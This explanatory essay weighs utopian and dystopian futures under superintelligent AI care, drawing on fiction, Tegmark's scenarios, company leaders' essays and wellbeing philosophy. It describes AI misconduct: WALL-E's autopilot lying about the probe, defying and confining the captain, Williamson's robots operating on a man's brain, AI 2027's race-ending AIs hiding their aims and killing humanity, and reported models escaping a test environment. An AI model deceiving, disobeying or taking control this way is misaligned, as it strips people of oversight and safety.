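# Life under the care of superintelligent AI: utopia, dystopia and what is at stake

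## What is meant by a future in which AI cares for humans?

Some writers on artificial intelligence describe a future in which machines far more capable than people run the world and look after humanity well. Nobody has to work, and machines provide food, medicine and protection. Some consider this paradise. Others think of the cruise ship in Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), whose passengers have every comfort but can hardly stand up. They can agree on every fact about such a future and still disagree about whether its people live well and whether anyone could reasonably accept it.

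The scenario rests on three assumptions: AI far surpasses people in ability, it wants them to do well, and it supplies what they need.

An AI with that much ability is a superintelligence, meaning that it greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields of thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in a 2014 book. IEEE's *hyper intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' association, explains that the words "virtually all" exclude systems that beat people only at a limited set of tasks, such as chess programs. An entry on the EA Forum adds that a superintelligence could in principle be biological, produced by genetic engineering, and that it might think better than people, think faster, or consist of many minds working together. These differences probably matter little for life under care, because in each case the carer knows more about medicine and engineering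 than the people in its care do, and quite possibly more about those people than they know about themselves.

The AI is benevolent, meaning that it acts for the good of humans, whether or not they can control it. It might therefore refuse a harmful order that an obedient AI would carry out. To assume benevolence is also to assume that engineers have solved the alignment problem, the problem of building an AI that reliably pursues the aims its makers intended. Engineers have not solved it, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, write that companies are not on track to align even an AI that could replace their own researchers. The assumption is still worth making, because if life under a benevolent AI turned out to be bad, better engineering would not make it good.

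Machines could supply only food, housing and medicine, leaving people to do the rest. Elon Musk described a much larger role for them in an interview with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, after the AI safety summit of November 2023. Quillette's *Robots, Rats and Hoverchairs*, an essay on AI in film, quotes him as predicting a world in which "no job is needed", though people could keep one for personal satisfaction. In a still broader version, machines would also supply friendship and make most of the decisions.

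Three further terms describe the people being cared for. Agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them so that one's choices make a difference. Autonomy is running one's life by one's own values and judgements. A man who works hard and successfully at a career his father picked for him may have much agency but little autonomy. Dependence is needing another party for something one cannot provide or replace oneself. A patient on a ventilator depends on the machine and on whoever maintains it, while someone who hires an accountant out of laziness does not depend on the accountant in this sense.

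Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's collective influence over the direction of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts it as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it, though they might remain numerous and prosperous. People can delegate a great many decisions without meeting this standard, as long as they can still change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. Keeping the formal right to decide is not enough to protect them, because a parliament could go on voting after its votes had stopped mattering. People use such terms much more loosely in public debate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of forecasts from November 2026, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who finds talk of humanity losing control confusing, since some people use it as a euphemism for extinction and others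 mean something far milder.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose influence without a coup by machines, as machines become the more competitive choice for labour, decisions, art and even companionship. States that no longer need their citizens' labour would then have little incentive to represent them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios but grants that they bring some realism to a debate that used to centre on sudden takeovers. Part of the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe is that the systems which now serve people would stop serving them. A benevolent AI would go on feeding and healing people even though they had no leverage over it, so only the loss of influence would remain.

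All this has become a practical question sooner than most people expected. In November 2026 Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the military news site Defense One that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. That estimate is quite uncertain, as METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher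 on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives superintelligence about one chance in three of arriving within a year at the current pace, according to a Japanese report, HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」*. thezvi puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if unslowed development had produced nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that humanity's actions over the next year will have great consequences, as Raj (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving*, and argued that society should not simply hand over control to AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). None of these forecasters is a sceptic, and including sceptics would widen the range, but a one-in-three chance is reason enough to ask what people would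 want from such a machine.

### The voyage of the Axiom

*WALL-E* comes up often in discussions of comfortable futures. Armon Dadgar, a software entrepreneur, complained in GeekWire in 2026 of a "WALL-E economy" in which people give up everything for comfort, including their free will. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has similarly pictured humanity as passengers on a cruise ship run by machines.

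In the film, a corporation called Buy n Large runs every part of life on Earth, buries the planet in rubbish and sends the population into space while robots clean up. An advertisement for its flagship, the *Axiom*, promises a five-year cruise with a 24-hour automated crew and hover chairs that make walking unnecessary. When the audience first sees the ship, in 2805, the captain announces that it is day 255,642 and the 700th anniversary of the cruise, which was meant to last five years.

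By then the passengers have grown huge and soft, with shrunken bones, and they look like babies. They lie in chairs that follow lines on the floor. They drink their meals from cups and talk through screens a few inches from their faces, even to someone floating beside them. When a passenger called John falls out of his chair, he cannot get up, and the other passengers drive past. The ship's loudspeakers announce that blue is the new red, and people press a button to turn their suits blue. The captain has little more to do than they do. Every system he checks is "unchanged", and he grumbles that the morning announcements are the one thing he gets to do.

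Then a probe brings a seedling back from Earth. It shows that the planet can support life again, and under the ship's original instructions a living plant triggers the voyage home. The autopilot, AUTO, has the captain's robot first mate steal the plant and reports that the probe's memory is faulty. When the plant turns up again, the captain orders a return, but AUTO refuses. The captain demands a reason, and AUTO plays him a secret recording from 2110, about the time the five years ran out. In it, the head of Buy n Large tells the autopilots that the clean-up has failed and that they must take control of everything and never go back. The captain protests that nearly seven centuries have passed and that the plant is green and growing. AUTO calls this irrelevant and assures him that he will survive on the *Axiom*. "I don't want to survive. I want to live," he answers, as quoted in IMDb's *WALL·E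 (2008)*. AUTO locks him in his quarters. The captain lures it back with an image of the plant, struggles to his feet, and flips its switch from automatic to manual. The ship flies home, where the passengers take up farming.

AUTO is not a superintelligence, since a man fools it with a projected image and it cannot weigh new evidence against an old order. It is not obviously benevolent either, since it keeps the passengers alive because somebody told it to. The blog post *A festive muse on the central alignment problem of WALL-E* (myndrws, 2023) attributes the captain's mistake to his belief that nobody outranks him, when earlier orders from people who did outrank him still bind the autopilot. Those orders did not visibly conflict with the captains' own until the plant arrived, so no captain had reason to notice. A wiser and kinder AUTO would have looked at the seedling and taken everybody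 home, or explained why it was too soon. Some of what disturbs audiences about the *Axiom* therefore comes from bad care, and tells them little about what good care would be like.

### Repairing the ship

The film combines at least five features that could occur separately: lost ability, lack of purpose, deception, lack of control and no way out. One can imagine removing each in turn, without restoring any, and ask at every step what is still objectionable.

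In the film, weightlessness causes some of the damage to the passengers' bodies, and a competent carer would treat it. If the ship also kept everyone fit and taught them to read, cook and navigate, the passengers would no longer be figures of fun, and they would cope far better if the machines ever failed. But the ship would still have no use for their abilities. A passenger who learned to navigate could draw correct charts, but nobody would steer by them. Better medicine cannot settle whether an ability loses its worth when nothing depends on it.

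A Quillette essay on WALL-E argues that the film is really about lack of purpose. It says that human beings need meaning, and that a life in which outsiders meet every need would not provide it. The essay leans on John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig. But Mill was ranking kinds of satisfaction, which does not show that people whose needs are met by others can have only the pig's kind. In the film, a passenger called Mary finds her life transformed when her screen breaks. She notices the stars, discovers that the ship has a pool, and falls in love with John, all while the machines go on supplying everything. Her story suggests that purpose takes attention and company, both of which a good carer could leave room for. The captain, however, wakes up because Earth is in trouble and he can help. Purpose may therefore depend on being needed,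 which is much harder to arrange on a ship that can run without people.

Suppose the passengers do find purposes. They raise children, write music and study the stars, and one group spends decades preparing for a return to Earth that AUTO has secretly cancelled. The members of that group have a kind of agency and plenty to do, but they are wasting their lives in a way they would resent if they knew.

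If AUTO published the order of 2110 and the result of every probe, the passengers would no longer be deceived, but honesty would not give them any power. The captain in the film did not know about the order, and AUTO refused to obey him. AUTO would still have refused if he had learned of the order on his first day. Honesty does not guarantee autonomy either. In the ship's nursery, a robot teaches toddlers that B is for Buy n Large, "your very best friend". A child could grow up knowing every fact about the voyage and still judge those facts by values that the ship's AI had chosen.

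In the next case, the captain can overrule the autopilot. The film's autopilot, AUTO, always had a manual switch on it, but the captains did not know of the hidden order, could barely stand, and faced a machine that would fight them for the switch. Even if the switch were easy to reach and AUTO complied, two problems would remain. First, only the captain would have control, and nobody has asked the passengers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise separates how much influence humans keep from which humans hold it. Second, the captain could use the switch badly. If Earth were still poisonous, a homesick captain could kill everyone aboard, and a benevolent superintelligence would nearly always judge such things better than he would. If control is only insurance against a bad autopilot, it becomes less valuable as the autopilot becomes more trustworthy. Some philosophers think people are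 owed control anyway, because a power that could interfere with them at will dominates them even if it never interferes.

The last change is to let the passengers leave. Hardly anyone today can leave Earth, and few people feel imprisoned here. Being unable to leave becomes a grievance when somebody prevents it, as AUTO does. Permission to leave is also worth little if nowhere else is habitable, as was the case in 2110, or if the passengers have forgotten how to live anywhere else. Everyone aboard in 2805 was born there, and their ancestors had agreed to five years. So suppose that the ship calls at a green Earth every spring, that those who leave get tools and training, and that they may come back. Individuals can then leave, but humanity as a whole may still be unable to if machines outclass the settlers at everything and most people never get off the ship.

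In this improved version of the ship, the passengers are fit and busy, know the truth, can overrule the autopilot, and stay because they like it. The machines still do all the work that keeps the passengers alive. Many people would find nothing left to object to. Anyone who still objects can't appeal to ill health, boredom, lies or force, and has to explain what is wrong with depending on a good carer, or with humanity being a passenger.

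## What versions of this future have been imagined?

Writers imagined life under the care of machines long before *WALL-E*. Most describe similar material comforts but differ over who rules, what people do all day, what they know about their situation, and whether anyone can leave.

### Machines that keep everyone safe

In *The Machine Stops*, the English novelist Forster (1909) imagined almost all of humanity living underground, each person alone in a small hexagonal room. Vashti, a woman about five feet high with a face "as white as a fungus", sits in an armchair and presses buttons for food, clothes, music or a hot bath. She spends her days giving and hearing short lectures by remote link, and knows several thousand people but never visits them. A committee nominally runs the Machine that provides all this, but nobody alive understands the whole of it, and people have begun to worship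 it.

Vashti's son Kuno wants to see the surface for himself. Instead of applying for a permit and a respirator, he finds his own way up, and the authorities threaten him with "Homelessness", expulsion into air that supposedly kills. Kuno discovers people living there. In *The Machine Stops*, a short commentary on the story, Kohn (1996) sees Kuno as a rebel against the loss of authenticity. Then the Machine starts to fail. Odd noises get into the music and the bath water smells, and people complain for a while before they get used to it. When the Machine stops, the people underground die.

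As with AUTO, that ending comes from bad care, since a superintelligence could foresee and repair the breakdown. The earlier part of the story is harder to dismiss, because everything still works. Vashti has music, ideas and company of a sort, and she is not unhappy, though she is disgusted when another person touches her.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), humanoid robots that never break down follow a single directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Underhill, who sells a cheaper and clumsier kind of robot, watches them take over his town. They offer a free trial, then permanent service to people who sign over their property. After that, the humanoids forbid anything that carries a risk, including most of what Underhill and his neighbours used to do. He cannot open the doors of his own house because only the humanoids can work them.

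Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids to end war, and he designed them so that no human, including himself, could interfere with them. He tries to destroy the machine that controls them and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, convinced that his memories of inventing them were a delusion. Underhill quickly assures them that he is very happy too. As they drive him home, he can think of nothing left to do, and he folds his hands.

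The humanoids are sincere, and Williamson gives no hint that they want anything for themselves. The fault is in their directive, which requires them to prevent harm and gives no weight to anything else people value. A better-designed AI would presumably let Underhill drive his own car. But any AI that decides what counts as harm could decide that discontent is an illness and cure it, and the people it cured could no longer tell anyone whether the cure was right.

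### Contentment by design

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a state run by ten human World Controllers, without AI. The state grows babies in bottles, sorts them into castes, and teaches them in their sleep to like the lives they are going to have. Adults work, play sport, sleep with whomever they please, and take a drug called soma when anything upsets them. Few of them have heard of Shakespeare, whose works one of the Controllers, Mustapha Mond, keeps in a safe.

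In Huxley's novel, Mond could shorten the working day considerably. He explains that the government once tried a four-hour day in Ireland, and it caused unrest and a large rise in the use of soma. The state therefore leaves its labour-saving inventions unused and gives the lower castes seven and a half hours of light work a day for their own good.

People who cannot fit in go to islands, where they live among others like them, and Mond calls this a reward. One exile, a writer, chooses the Falklands because he thinks bad weather will improve his work. John, an outsider who grew up on a reservation in New Mexico and claims the right to be unhappy, asks to go as well. Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment of keeping John in society.

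Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" (1967) pictures computers living peacefully alongside animals in meadows and forests, while people, freed from work, return to nature. It describes no government. Brautigan repeatedly interrupts the poem to say he wants this future soon, and readers have long disagreed about whether he is sincere. The title is also ambiguous, since "watched over" can mean cared for or kept under guard.

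The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks worked out a much fuller utopia in his novels about the Culture. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes it as a civilisation of seven or eight humanoid species living mostly in space. Its founders formed a loose federation about nine thousand years ago because their ships and habitats needed each other's support to stay independent of the nation-states and businesses they had grown out of. In Banks's account, people and machines gained their freedom from human rulers together.

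In Iain M. Banks's fictional Culture, artificial intelligences called Minds run nearly everything. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes them as having almost infinite power and governing the worlds where citizens live, most of which are enormous rings orbiting stars. Citizens live for up to 400 years and don't need money. They play games, study, throw parties, change sex if they like, and work only as a hobby, as a keen gardener does. They can vote on large questions, and individuals or factions can leave the Culture.

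They still have trouble giving their lives meaning when the Minds do almost everything better. Many apply to join Contact, the service that deals with other civilisations, but few get in. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised the Culture for this. The New Atlantis calls the Culture a liberal utopia with dark places and perhaps the seeds of its own critique. One dark place is Special Circumstances, Contact's secret service. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a bored champion into playing a tournament in a hostile empire, though he is formally free to refuse. The reader learns on the last page that the drone was working for Special Circumstances all along.

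### Tegmark's scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark tried to lay out the range of possible outcomes in *Life 3.0* (2017), whereas novelists choose details that make a good story. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) lists twelve of these outcomes in a sentence or two each. In six, nobody is under the care of a stronger AI or living on its terms. Humanity may destroy itself, lose to the machines, or hand over to them as it would to its children, an idea that the roboticist Hans Moravec also defended. It may stop AI research through a surveillance state, or give up modern technology. A single AI, the "gatekeeper", may do nothing except prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. Humans survive in all of the other six.

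In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, an AI runs society and enforces strict rules. Everybody knows this, and most people approve. The world is divided into sectors for different tastes, such as art, religion and pleasure. People can move between sectors, but the AI has authority in all of them.

The "protector god" has as much power but hides it. It steps in only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny, and many of them doubt that it exists. An AI that must stay hidden can't suddenly cure all cancer, so some people would presumably die to preserve everyone else's sense of being in charge, even though the arrangement sounds gentler than a dictatorship. Nobody could agree to it or object to it, either.

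A "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Innovation Vista, a consultancy, classes it with the friendly AIs that coexist with people because they want to. That is a stretch, even though zookeepers may be fond of their animals, because an all-powerful AI that keeps people in misery either does not care much about their good or has badly misunderstood it.

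In the "enslaved god" scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use it to make extraordinary technology and wealth, so the outcome depends on who those people are. According to Shortform's *The Positive Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans*, a summary of Tegmark's book, he accepts that they might use it to build a humanist utopia. They might equally build something like Huxley's World State. If the AI has experiences, human comfort would also rest on something close to slavery.

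The two remaining scenarios rely more on institutions than on kindness. In the "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace because they respect property rights. Machines and humans have separate zones, and people are safe as long as the superintelligences keep respecting their property rights. In the "egalitarian utopia", humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and receive a guaranteed income. Shortform describes a similar world in which people may work for extra money but can hardly find a productive job, because everything they might sell is already free. Innovation Vista adds that nobody there has an incentive to build a superintelligence, so the comfort comes from ordinary automation.

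IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* mentions that Tegmark asked people online to vote on which future they would prefer. The names of the futures must influence such a vote, since "protector god" and "zookeeper" already imply a judgment. Voters would need to know much more about daily life in each world to judge them fairly.

### What the builders promise

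The heads of two leading AI companies have published their own hopeful accounts of this future. Both men sell the technology, which is a reason for some caution, but both acknowledge that it could go badly wrong.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took the title of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) from Brautigan. In it he imagined AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guessed that this AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, defeat most diseases, and perhaps let people live as long as they want. In his future, democracies stay in charge and become fairer, partly because AI helps judges to be impartial without replacing them. He worries about people who refuse the new technologies, but he does not think it right to coerce them.

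He is fairly relaxed about whether people would still find meaning. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this does not seem to bother them much. He enjoys swimming, video games and talking to friends, none of which has economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. People could still spend years on a very difficult project even if an AI could do it better.

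The economy worries Amodei more. For a while humans would keep the jobs, or parts of jobs, at which machines had the smallest advantage. Eventually AI would become so good and so cheap that this would no longer work, and society would need a new arrangement. That could be a universal basic income, or an economy in which AI systems give humans resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding, with that judgement ultimately derived from human values. Amodei offers the second idea only as a possibility and admits that all his proposals have problems. But people who live on rewards chosen by AI systems may keep little more than the formal right to decide.

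Amodei ends the essay with the Culture, whose principles he considers similar to his own, and with *The Player of Games*, in which the Culture's champion beats the emperor of a hostile empire at the empire's own game. Amodei takes this to show that fairness, cooperation and autonomy are a winning strategy. But the champion is blackmailed into going, which fits less well with autonomy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei described the earlier essay as a dream of a civilisation that had reached adulthood. He wrote that humanity is now entering a turbulent rite of passage, and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

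Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects less of a break with the present. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the ways that matter most, as people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to get rich so fast that new policies become affordable. He argues that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs, since they have plenty of food and seem to be amusing themselves. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look very fake to us and feel important to the people who do them.

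In Altman's account of control, engineers first solve the alignment problem, and companies then make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely so that no person, company or country has too much of it. Users get a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on". Many people would live much as they do now, while some would "plug in" to computers through brain interfaces. Altman does not explain how a society would enforce its bounds on systems cleverer than all of its members.

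The blogger Zvi liked much of Altman's essay, but in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* he accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it will not be. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Altman now thinks the singularity has begun, expects it to be hugely positive, and is thinking about what comes next for the first time in more than a decade. This came a week after news that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models had still been pursuing a task given by humans, and that the singularity would require an AI that sets its own goals.

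### The two endings of AI 2027

AI 2027 (2025) is a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also produced some of the forecasts in the previous section. It has two endings, which diverge when the leading company, "OpenBrain", has to decide how to respond to signs that its best model is deceiving it.

In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts that model down and builds safer ones. Control passes to an Oversight Committee of ten to twenty people, about half of them technology executives and half officials, including the US president. By 2029 disease and poverty are declining, and some people hold makeshift government jobs while others collect a generous basic income. Humanity could easily become a society of "superconsumers" dulled by luxury, and many people do live as consumers and are happy enough. Others turn to religion or look for their own solutions. Everyone has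 a superintelligent adviser on their phone, which tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government also has a superintelligent surveillance system, which mostly limits itself to real crime. From about 2030, people settle the solar system.

The scenario leaves open who rules after that. The committee may give up its power to Congress and eventually to the public, or it may keep that power, probably forever. A summary on the AI 2027 website calls this ending a "committee takeover" and says the committee thankfully uses its power largely for the good of the world. The forecasters present this ending as their best guess at how humanity might muddle through, not as a recommendation.

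In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AIs hide that they care nothing for people, and they merge with their Chinese counterparts. By 2029 most diseases are curable, poverty has ended, and there is peace. People pretend to do their jobs or live on a luxurious basic income, and most of them choose "hyper-entertainment". Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but people trust them more with each week that passes without incident. In mid-2030 the AIs release biological weapons and kill everyone. They later breed human-like creatures, about as close to people as corgis are to wolves, who sit in imitation offices and approve of everything they see.

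In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a recommended scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. The two governments would enforce it through the chip supply, with advanced chips sold only to licensed customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that this supply is easy to control because so few firms design or make the chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the introduction to an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, stresses that the process is meant to stay reversible. The economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by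 the mid-2030s. If that is right, most Americans would be without paid work several years before any superintelligence existed to look after them.

### The versions side by side

| Version | Who rules? | What do people do all day? | What do they know? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forster's Machine | The Machine, under a committee that does not understand it | Lectures, music, remote conversation | Little about the Machine or the surface | Short visits by permit; expulsion as a punishment |
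| Huxley's World State | Ten human Controllers | Light work, sport, sex, soma | What the state taught them | Misfits go to islands |
| Williamson's humanoids | The humanoids | Almost nothing | That nobody can stop the humanoids | No |
| Brautigan's poem | Perhaps the machines | Live among animals | Unstated | Unstated |
| Banks's Culture | The Minds, with some popular votes | Games, study, parties, hobbies | Most things, apart from secret operations | Yes, alone or in groups |
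| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | The AI | Whatever their sector offers | That the AI rules | Only to another sector |
| Tegmark's protector god | The AI, in hiding | Run their own affairs, as they think | Many doubt that the AI exists | No |
| Tegmark's zookeeper | The AI | Live like zoo animals | That they are captives | No |
| Tegmark's enslaved god | The AI's human controllers | Depends on the controllers | Depends on the controllers | Depends on the controllers |
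| Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Owners of property, human and machine | Live on their own land or among machines | Unstated | Yes, between zones |
| Tegmark's egalitarian utopia | The people, without a superintelligence | Free time on a guaranteed income | Unstated | Unstated |
| Amodei | Democratic governments | Friends, games, hard projects | A great deal, as information is free | They may refuse the technology |
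| Altman | Society sets bounds, users choose within them | Families, hobbies, jobs that look fake to us | Unstated | They may live much as now |
| AI 2027, slowdown | The Oversight Committee, perhaps later the public | Consumption, religion, makeshift jobs | Honest advice, except on certain topics | Into space, under the same government |
| AI 2027, race, before mid-2030 | The AIs, in secret | Hyper-entertainment, pretend jobs | They wrongly think the AIs are on their side | No |
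| AI Futures Project's plan | Governments, under a US–China deal | Mostly unpaid activities | More than now about AI companies | The process is meant to stay reversible |

Nobody could sort these worlds into good and bad ones from figures for health, income and working hours alone. A survey of the inhabitants would not help much either, because approval counts in a world's favour only if the ruler did not produce it. In Conn's summaries, the benevolent dictator and the zookeeper both have overwhelming power, and the clearest difference is that people like living under the first and hate living under the second. But Huxley's citizens also like their world, because the state trained them to, and Sledge was delighted with the humanoids after they had operated on him.

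The two endings of AI 2027 illustrate how people under the care of AI could be in danger without knowing it. Their accounts of 2028 are almost word for word the same in places. In both, the AIs in government handle the loss of jobs so well that "people are happy to be replaced". Someone living in either world would have the same medicines and income, and no safe way to find out which world it was, even though in one of them everybody has about two years to live. A benevolent AI would remove that danger, but people might still not know they were safe, because they would have to take its benevolence on trust.

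The right to leave separates the Culture from the humanoids more clearly than from the World State, which also lets some people go. But Mond decides who may leave the World State, and he keeps John because John interests him, whereas a citizen of the Culture needs nobody's permission. The exiles on the islands are also the only people in Huxley's world who have grown tired of its pleasures. Before everyone else was born, the state made sure they would hardly want to leave.

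Purpose is the least reliable sign of whether an imagined future is a utopia. The Culture is one even though its citizens have no jobs, while Huxley's citizens do. Mond's seven and a half hours of unnecessary work and Altman's future of fake but satisfying jobs look similar, because in both, people do things that machines could do for them and feel better for it. But Mond's workers never chose their work and do not know that it is unnecessary, whereas Altman's would presumably know and would choose it anyway.

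## Would the people in it live good lives?

Imagine a passenger called Ruth on the improved version of the *Axiom*, where people are fit, know the truth and may leave. She likes her friends and expects to enjoy today about as much as she enjoyed yesterday. When a visitor asks whether anything is missing from her life, she thinks it over and says no. The visitor might believe she is content but still doubt that she is living well.

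Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is only useful for getting something else. Ruth's medicine is useful because it keeps her free of pain, but nobody would want it for its own sake. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in dividing theories of wellbeing into three families, based on pleasure, on satisfied desire, and on a list of goods. This division is standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

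### Pleasure, desire and a list of goods

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad. By their standard Ruth is doing very well, probably better than most people alive today. They might ask whether she could have more pleasure, since contentment is a fairly mild form of it and a carer who understood her brain could perhaps offer something stronger. They would not mind if AUTO lied to her, so long as she never found out and nothing unpleasant came of it.

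Desire theorists hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants. On the usual version, what she wants has to actually happen, but she need not feel anything when it does. Ruth wants her friends to like her. If they are only pretending, her life is going worse than she thinks, even if they keep up the pretence until she dies. The same is true of the passengers preparing for the secretly cancelled return to Earth, however happy they are.

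Ruth has the few things she wants, so desire theorists should rate her life highly. This standard is a bit too easy to meet, because a carer can prevent unmet desires by getting rid of desires as well as by fulfilling them. An AI that taught every child to want only what the ship had in stock would meet it perfectly. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed. Whether Ruth lives well then depends on what she would want if she knew what else she could have, and we can't tell that from her answer to the visitor.

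Objective list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Their lists usually include knowledge, achievement and friendship, and often pleasure. On this view, if Ruth knew nothing about the stars outside her window and had never finished anything difficult, her life would be missing something, and she might never notice. Critics ask who decides what belongs on the list, and how something can be good for Ruth if she doesn't care about it at all.

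All three groups would approve of Ruth's health and the friends whose company she enjoys, and would condemn the miserable life of humans under Tegmark's zookeeper. They disagree about deception, which hedonists count as harmless if it never causes pain. If the ship trained a passenger to want very little, hedonists and simple desire theorists would call her life excellent, but list theorists would call it poor. On the improved ship, where people have real friends and know the truth, the main good they might still lack is achievement.

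### The experience machine

The most famous argument against hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like. The user floats in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain through electrodes, so that he seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. He picks his experiences from a large library, comes out every two years to choose more, and doesn't know while inside that none of it is happening. In a version from 1989, the user goes in for life, and "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" supply the machines. Everyone else can have one too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others.

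The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If only the way a life feels from the inside makes it good for the person living it, then a life in the machine is better for that person than an ordinary life with less pleasant experiences.
2. A life in the machine is not better for that person.
3. Therefore something other than the way a life feels makes it good for the person living it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and hedonists must accept the first premise, so the dispute is about the second. Nozick expected his readers to refuse the machine. Their refusal alone would not prove the premise, since most people also want wealth, which is not good in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about contact with reality because it is good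 for them. The inference fails if people refuse the machine for some other reason, such as fear of electrodes.

Nozick himself gave three reasons for the refusal. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with something deeper than a world that humans have made. This last reason would also count against the ship, because an AI built nearly everything the passengers see, though they can look out at the stars.

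He also asked whether anyone would wish a deceived life on their children. He described a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family, while critics snicker behind his back, his partner has affairs and his children detest him. The man enjoys his life because he believes these people love and admire him, and he wants that to be true. Nozick also argued that the total amount of happiness is not all that counts, since most people would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets sadder by the same amount. Ruth's life stays about equally pleasant throughout, and someone who agrees with Nozick might want it to get happier over time.

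Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions whether the machine is a problem only for hedonists. Philosophers often treat it that way because most people want reality and would not get it in the machine. But a minority would like to plug in, and on a simple desire theory the machine would be good for them. An AI could enlarge that minority by bringing up children who did not care whether anything was real. Nozick himself did not rely on desire, since he thought that people want a connection to reality because it is valuable, and that it would be valuable even if they stopped wanting it.

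### What people choose when someone asks them

Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students in New Zealand. Sixty-six of them, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. But about a third of these students ignored the terms of the offer, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said that they had responsibilities to people outside. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople.

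Felipe De Brigard had reversed the scenario in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates with no training in philosophy to imagine being told that, by mistake, they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine, and to say whether they would leave. He gave each of three versions to 24 students. When the students were told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose to return to them. That fell to 13 per cent when they were told they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and was 50 per cent when they were told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

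De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. He kept this view in a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), and added that people may also refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

His experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent, or three students out of 24, and someone who cares a great deal about reality might still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. It is better to compare Weijers's 84 per cent with the half or so who chose to leave the machine in the other two versions, though the two studies used different students in different countries. As the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out, leaving also meant losing everyone they had ever known.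 That about half still chose reality suggests that it mattered a great deal to them.

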